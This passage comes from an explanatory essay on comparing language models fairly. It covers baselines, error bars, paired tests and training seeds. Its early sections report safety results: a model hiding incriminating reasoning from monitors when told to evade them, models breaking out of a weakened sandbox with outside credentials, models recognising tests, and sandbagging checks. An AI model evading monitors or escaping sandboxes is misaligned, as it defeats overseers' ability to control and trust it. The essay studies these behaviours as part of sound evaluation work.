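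Test settings affect these results as much as they affect mathematics scores. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself, but generally took figures for other developers' models from their publications or from public leaderboards. Comparisons between Claude models are therefore more likely to share a setup than comparisons with GPT models. Results for a single Claude model also depend on the instructions and safeguards used with it. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai, and Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without some of the safeguards it uses in production.

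OpenAI's headline alignment figure needs a different caution. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming tool, and Astra received roughly half as many higher-severity flags as Sol. The number of flags per task depends on how often a model misbehaves (m) and on what share of the misbehaviour the monitor notices (d):

flags per task = m × d

If the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning and detected 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but 70% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean 43% less misbehaviour. If it detected only 40% of Astra's, misbehaviour wouldn't have fallen at all. OpenAI found that Astra is better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. That evidence comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitors, so a loss of detection that large seems unlikely in ordinary coding, but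 a smaller one would still exaggerate the gain.

### One result against four baselines

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios.

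| Baseline | Its rate | Fall to Mythos 5.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 35.9 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 17.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.2 |

Mythos 5.2 breaks out far less often than Mythos 5.1 in this test, but not measurably less often than Opus 5.5. If the 1,800 scenarios per model were independent, the margin of error on the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would be about 1.2 points either way. It is probably larger, because scenarios written for one test tend to resemble each other. Opus 5.5 had reached its low rate by 22 September, so whatever produced the improvement is unlikely to be unique to Mythos 5.2.

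The new models also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The reasoning applied earlier to OpenAI's anti-scheming study gives a rough bound on this effect. Recognition alone could explain the fall from 21% to 3.1% only if Mythos 5.2 recognised at least 85% of the scenarios as tests and never escaped in those. That is a demanding condition, so the fall is probably at least partly real. Far less recognition would be enough to explain the 2-point gap with Sonnet 5.5.

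### What a comparison with the last product leaves out

The difference between two releases has two parts. Write T for what a developer's whole tuning process adds to its pretrained model, so that T = S(release) − S(pretrained). Then

S(new) − S(old) = [S(new pretrained) − S(old pretrained)] + [T(new) − T(old)]

Suppose an old pretrained model scores 40 on a hypothetical safety test and the product tuned from it scores 80, while a new pretrained model scores 60 and its product 85. The new product scores 5 points higher than the old one, but tuning added only 25 points, compared with 40 before. A developer who saw only the two products' scores might attribute the improvement to a better tuning method when it came from better pretraining data.

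OpenAI says that its alignment improvements to Astra ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. The comparison with Sol can support the claim that these changes worked as a whole, but can't show which of them did. Outsiders know even less about Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!* lists its parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

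For a customer who only wants to know whether to upgrade, the previous product is the natural baseline. But a release that misbehaves less often isn't necessarily safer to use, because a more capable model can do more damage each time. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level of cybersecurity capability. If Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol but did twice the damage each time, the expected harm would be the same. In a milder example of risk rising between releases, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

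Customers may also be using more than one model. When Fable's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Opus model answers instead. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, so customers now get more of their answers from the new model. A test of the public product would measure that shift together with any change in the model's own behaviour. Fable and the Mythos of the same version have identical weights, so any reliable difference between them in a test comes from the safeguards.

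A baseline that moves with each release can also hide a slow decline. If five releases in a row are each 1 point worse than the last, and each comparison has a margin of error of 2 points, every drop falls within the margin, even though the fifth model is 5 points worse than the original baseline. The recent system cards don't show a decline that long. But Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, and Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on the same kind of test, so a fixed older baseline would be informative.

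Using the last product as a baseline also carries over any mistakes in its assessment to the new model. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 based part of its risk assessment on Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying properties. By 1 September, Anthropic had raised its general assessment of alignment risk from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

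Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses experience with earlier models as one of several arguments that the current ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. It also draws on deliberately adversarial training experiments, the specific training processes and the alignment assessment itself. The report lists as one of its limitations that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, which would make earlier models a poor guide to current ones.

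### Helpful-only versions and other snapshots

Anthropic says that it takes snapshots of its models at various points during training and that one version, the helpful-only model, has no safeguards. Results in the system card come from the final snapshots unless otherwise specified.

Anthropic mainly uses helpful-only models to measure dangerous abilities. A fully trained model may refuse to plan an influence campaign, and its low score would then reflect the refusal rather than its ability. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of one such test on Claude Mythos Preview, gives this as the reason for using a model with reduced harmlessness training. The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for the model and used simulated people as targets.

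The same precaution matters when a baseline model can refuse tasks. On a test of rediscovering 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, the new model, Mythos 5.2, found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. With the safeguards on, some of Opus 5.5's refusals would have counted as failures, and Mythos 5.2's lead would have looked larger than 8.3 points.

A helpful-only model could also serve as an alignment baseline. If Anthropic gave the same harmful requests to the helpful-only and final versions of one model, the difference in their responses would estimate the effect of the harmlessness training and safeguards, with size and pretraining held constant. It wouldn't measure the effect of tuning as a whole, because the helpful-only model has already had much of that tuning. The label "helpful-only" can also refer to different things. The card for Mythos 5.1 describes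 a version without any safeguards, while the card for Opus 5.5 describes a variant with "reduced safety training", which might still refuse some requests.

Anthropic has run at least one check, for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), across four versions of a model. In the company's account, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only model. If each version supplied about a quarter of the transcripts, a sandbagging rate near 5% would have a margin of error of almost 3 percentage points, so the check could detect a large change during training but probably not a small one.

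Outside evaluators sometimes receive these versions too. Anthropic lets them test models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. This gives them better access than the public has, but the version they test may not be the one released. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an early relative of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model.

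### Secrecy and the case for disclosure

OpenAI's overview gives no reason for leaving out Astra's pretrained version, but it lists encrypted checkpoints and stricter isolation among the protections OpenAI adopted for models of this class. A likely reason for keeping the pretrained weights private is that they contain much of what makes Astra dangerous in cybersecurity and have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Commercial secrecy is another plausible reason.

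Security is a strong reason not to release the weights of such a model but a much weaker reason not to publish its scores, since a table of refusal rates before and after each stage would help an attacker very little. A raw pretrained model's score is hard to interpret, but developers could test the model with a standard prompt, as outside researchers did with Olmo.

Ai2, by contrast, argued in its announcement of Olmo 3 that sharing only the final model "misses the crucial context needed for modifications and improvements" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). In *Open by design* (2026), it added that researchers without weights, data and methods are left studying a black box. By November, Ai2 was crediting independent researchers who used its open models with uncovering unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge, and with tracing the origins of a model's reasoning. Ai2 has an interest in this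 argument, having won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build open models. But the sycophancy figures for Olmo and Tülu support it, because outsiders could not have obtained them from the final models alone.

Open releases are also getting larger. On the day OpenAI released Astra, IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released six models called K2 Horizon with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that IFM's founder, Eric Xing, said he wanted to show policymakers that openness and competitive performance are compatible. The largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion parameters and the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion, so researchers can test whether stage effects measured on small models hold at more than ten times the size. Only OpenAI and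 Anthropic can check whether they hold for Astra or Mythos.

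## How to choose, test and report a comparison model

Since 2024, researchers who re-tested published gains or estimated their uncertainty have recommended ways to run such comparisons. Together, their recommendations form a procedure that begins before anyone trains a model.

### State the claim, then pick the baseline

An evaluator should first write down a claim that the results could contradict, such as "this training raises this model's MATH-500 score by at least three points". This claim specifies the test, the baseline and the smallest gain worth detecting. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating in advance whether a test has enough questions to detect that gain.

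| Claim | Baseline | Training runs of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| This model is better than the one it came from | Starting checkpoint | One |
| This method improves models of this kind | Starting checkpoint | Several |
| This method beats more supervised training at equal cost | Starting checkpoint with that extra training | Several, and several of the baseline |
| Customers should switch to this product | The product they use now | None beyond the release |

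When researchers attribute a gain to one training step, the baseline should differ from the new model only in that step. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) warn in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that developers typically cherry-pick competitors for their comparisons unless one model is clearly in the lead. Using the checkpoint from just before the training step prevents developers from cherry-picking the baseline.

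The evaluator should then add the starting model with a good prompt, and a trivial rule. Both take little effort, and earlier cases show why they matter. A fixed opening about Python raised one untrained model's score by 15 points, and copying three sentences matched or beat a tuned summariser. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, gives similar advice after auditing language-model methods for classifying linked documents, such as papers that cite each other. A simple baseline that combined word counts with the links between documents came within three points of the best language-model result, or beat it, on 15 of 24 tasks. Some of the language-model methods' gains were real, since they were significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks that Podstawski could test.

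### Tune the baseline as hard as the new method

Tuning a baseline as carefully as the new method can remove false gains without hiding real ones. Work on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, offers clear evidence of this because nearly everyone uses the same baseline, AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that fair tuning removed most of the advantages claimed over AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, even the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), no alternative beat a carefully tuned AdamW on two of four tasks, but two optimizers clearly beat it on a third.

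A claim of equal tuning effort needs a unit, such as the number of settings or trials. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which concerns preference tuning, tried the same number of settings for each dataset, and Podstawski gave every baseline 50 trials. Staff time also matters for prompts. Two people spent an hour each on InstructGPT's prompted baseline. Models given equal effort may still need different settings. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that copying AdamW's settings to a new optimizer can put the new one at a disadvantage. Copying a prompt or temperature from one model to another can also make a comparison unfair.

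### The best of many settings looks better than it is

Tuning by picking the prompt with the highest test score tends to overstate that prompt's accuracy, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and an evaluator tests each on a different set of 100 questions. Chance typically moves each score by about 4.9 points, so the best of the 20 will average about 69%, then fall back to about 60% on new questions. A developer who tries 20 prompts for the new model and one for the baseline can therefore expect a nine-point gain even if the two models are equally accurate. The inflation is smaller when all prompts are tested on the same questions, because their scores then rise and fall together.

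In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect with real prompts. They used two automatic tuners, random search and the program DSPy, to find prompts for 11 open models at four budgets. They then scored the shortlisted prompts on mathematics and law questions that the tuners hadn't seen. The table shows how many points higher, on average, two ways of reporting the winner were than the researchers' reference score.

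| Subject and tuner | Pick and score on the same questions | Pick on half, score on the other half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

The first column of numbers overstates the winner's curse. The reference comes from a rule that spreads weight over the whole shortlist, giving a prompt that scores 40% only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%. Much of the 3.06 points may therefore be the real advantage of a good prompt over an average one, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules estimate different quantities. The last column gives a better estimate of the curse, at a little under one point. Podstawski found that choosing training settings by their test scores had an effect of similar size, raising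 accuracy by 0.30 points on average and 0.91 at most.

A one-point difference is small compared with the disputed gains in mathematics, but it can determine which of two similar methods scores higher. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing settings on one set of questions and reporting scores on another.

The same problem arises when developers choose between training runs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that Tülu 3's developers kept the best of several runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the training data. The paper used the same procedure with five seeds. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs will average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Releasing the best run is sensible, but using it as evidence for the method requires five runs of the baseline as well.

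### Run every model in one setup

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* shows how much the same model's mathematics score can vary. The researchers first tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH-500, changing one condition at a time.

| What changed | Largest reported change in score |
|---|---|
| Random seed for sampling answers | 15 points |
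| Temperature | 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

The paper calls the seed figures standard deviations, but they are probably ranges, since independent answers to 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. It also describes score differences due to software as generally one or two points. But in its only test of this, one model scored 26.6% with both programs, and a second model scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other.

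Tuned models scored highest with a mathematics prompt in their own chat format and lower without either the prompt or the format. Some pretrained models, however, may do better without a template. Cutting answers short lowered scores, especially on problems that need long solutions.

The researchers then re-tested published models in the same setup, averaging ten runs on the small tests and three on the larger ones. These are some of the gains over each starting model.

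| Model tuned by reinforcement learning | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill 1.5B | 7.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 | −0.9 | 12.2 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 | 0.1 | 15.1 |
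| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 | 15.7 | 19.3 |

R1-Distill had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. The researchers found robust gains for only one of the models tuned from it, DeepScaleR. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, which disappeared on re-testing. Gains over pretrained Qwen models were much larger and statistically significant. However, LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on AIME 2024 but not on the newer AIME 2025, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to the older test.

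They also conclude that Alibaba's own instruction-tuned models remain better than the RL-tuned ones, except for Open Reasoner Zero. Their scores are more mixed than that. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B led on MATH-500 with 82.9%, but scored 15.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 30.7% for LIMR. Open Reasoner Zero scored lower than its instruction-tuned counterpart on Minerva.

Supervised models generalised better to AIME 2025, but they had learned from larger models' solutions. That comparison mixes the effects of training method and teacher quality, so it doesn't show that supervised training is better.

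The standard that the researchers propose follows from these tests:

- Run every model with the same software on the same type of hardware, and publish the setup.
- Use at least ten runs on small tests, and report the mean and standard deviation.
- Find the best temperature and top-p for each model, then keep them fixed across tests.
- Allow long answers and use each tuned model's own chat format.
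- Use an answer parser that recognises equivalent expressions.
- Release the code, prompts and outputs.

### Copied scores and re-run scores

A team can take its baseline's score from an earlier paper or run the baseline again, and both are risky. Podstawski found a paper with a comparison in which all 32 baseline scores were identical to those in an earlier paper, with no statement that they came from there. Copying is safe only if the conditions match. Even with the same data split, two papers reported 94.23% and 81.76% for the same method.

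Stoltz and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that developers who re-score their competitors also control how well those competitors do. They cite the audit of seven reinforcement-learning papers and a review from another field. The review found that, of 76 papers claiming machine learning could solve a class of equations faster than standard methods, 60 had underreported the standard methods' performance.

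The safest course is to run the baseline again and compare the result with published scores before training. For example, a 49.4% score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 was nearly five standard errors below the 64.3% that others measured. A gap that large is a reason to stop and look for a fault in the setup.

### How large a difference has to be

The standard error of a score estimates how far chance typically moves it. The formula given earlier for win rates, √[w(1 − w)/n], also applies to the share of n questions a model answers correctly. If two scores come from independent runs, the standard error of their difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). On 30 problems, scores of 50% and 40% have standard errors of 9.1 and 8.9 points, so the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 13. Researchers usually want a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, or 25 points here. On 500 problems,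 a score near 64% has a standard error of about 2 points, and two such scores need to differ by about 6 points to meet the same standard.

Chance enters in two ways, because the model may answer differently next time and another set of questions might be harder. With K answers to each question, Miller's formula becomes

SE² = (V_questions + V_answers/K)/n

where V_questions is the variation in difficulty between questions and V_answers is the average variation between answers to the same question. Extra answers reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, ten answers per question cut the standard error by 37%, and no number of answers can cut it by more than 42%.

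FastCuRL's 4.7-point gain on AIME 2025 illustrates the difference. The standard deviation between runs was 3.7 points for FastCuRL and 5.2 for the starting model. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the gain is √[(3.7² + 5.2²)/10], or 2.0 points. The gain is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real on those 30 problems, although the paper says that it didn't carry over significantly. Another 30 problems could still give a different result.

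Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. Miller explains that doing so can turn variation between answers into variation between questions, which repeated answers can't remove. Evaluators can still choose the temperature at which the model performs best.

### Compare the models question by question

Pairing removes much of the error that comes from the choice of questions. If a test happens to be hard, both models score lower and the difference between them barely changes. In general,

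Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

so the error shrinks as the two models' results become more alike. Take an invented test of 500 questions on which both models solve 270, only the tuned model solves 60, and only the baseline solves 40. The scores are 66% and 62%. If the evaluator has only these totals, the four-point gain has a standard error of 3.0 points and could easily be chance. With question-by-question results, b = 60 and c = 40, and the standard error is

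√[b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n = √99.2/500

or 2.0 points. The gain is now just large enough to count as significant, at no extra cost.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the smallest difference between typical models that each kind of comparison can detect on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points, a paired one about 8, and a paired one that averages many answers per problem between 2 and 4. These data all come from tests with right answers, so pairing may help more or less on judged tests of helpfulness or safety.

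Related questions require one more correction to the standard error. DROP, on which InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Safety tests that reword the same request many times have the same problem. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles both pairing and grouping.

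*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a simple check on the whole analysis, which is to compare two samples from the same model. If the method often finds a significant difference, its error bars are too small. The paper cites an estimate that typical error bars are 40 to 60% too small.

### Repeat the training, not only the test

These calculations treat both models as fixed. They can show that one tuned model beats its starting model, but not that the same method would succeed again with a new training seed. Sampling more answers can't settle this, because they all come from the same weights. Adding more questions may not help either. Wang explains that sampling noise affects each question separately, so it averages out over a long test, whereas a training seed can shift many answers together.

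Reinforcement learning results varied between training runs long before language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment with simulated robots in which changing only the random seed produced learning curves that didn't overlap. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was roughly twice the usual error bar.

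*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO, using three training seeds on AIME problems.

| Seed | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, Cue-GRPO | pass@256, GRPO | pass@256, Cue-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| 42 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 44.4 | 46.7 |

The main experiment used seed 42, which happens to favour Cue-GRPO most on both measures. From that run alone, Cue-GRPO seems better with one attempt, but it does worse with the other two seeds. With 256 attempts, it does better with all three seeds.

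Averages over several tests vary less than scores on a single test. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged between 49.5% and 50.2% over six tests, while their AIME 2024 scores ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%. Large effects also take fewer runs to detect. *QLPO* (2026), which aims to shorten answers, cut their length by 27% on one model and 49% on another, but changed accuracy by less than the variation between seeds.

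Measures of values also vary between runs. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models by five routes on data with different mixtures of political views, using three seeds. The typical standard deviation of the agreement score was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and route. Because this range is sixfold, a team can't safely use another project's estimate of noise. Its own estimate from three runs will also be rough. At 95% confidence, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the measured one.

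### What to publish

Miller recommends reporting the difference between two models' scores with its paired standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the scores. The report should also give the number of questions, groups and training runs. Podstawski says that copied scores should be labeled, and that a non-significant difference is not evidence that two models are equal. For example, if a safety score falls by 1 point with a margin of error of 4, the true change could be a 5-point loss.

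Wang asks the people who run leaderboards to release results for each question, ideally with several answers from each model. Without per-question results, outsiders can't compare two models question by question, so they need a much larger difference in scores to be confident that the models differ. Individual answers also let readers find parsing errors, and the starting and tuned checkpoints let them try another prompt.

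### When only a few runs are affordable

Researchers should first check the starting model's score with a good prompt and suitable settings. This needs no training, and in the mathematics cases it changed gains by about 15 points, far more than the training seeds did in the experiments above. Saving and pairing answers takes almost no extra effort. Moving from 30 problems to 500 similar ones cuts the standard error by a factor of four and requires only more computing time to generate the answers.

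Extra training runs are much more expensive, and whether they are worthwhile depends on the size of the claimed gain. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, and a team trains m models with each of two methods, the difference between the methods' mean scores has a standard error of s√(2/m) from training noise. If s is 1 point, the standard error is 1.4 points with one run per method and 0.8 with three. A 15-point lead therefore hardly needs repeat runs, but a 1-point lead is still doubtful after three runs per method.

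If the baseline is the starting checkpoint, all the training runs can go to the new method, because the checkpoint doesn't change. If the claim is that one method beats another, each method should get half the runs. With four runs, an even split gives a standard error of 1.0 × s for the difference between the methods, and a three-to-one split gives 1.15 × s, where s is the standard deviation between runs of the same method.

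A team can skip wide searches for better settings if it skips them for both models. A developer that can train its largest model only once can still claim that this model improved. To claim that the method works in general, it could repeat the training on smaller models, though the variation between those runs would only roughly indicate how much the large model's results would vary.
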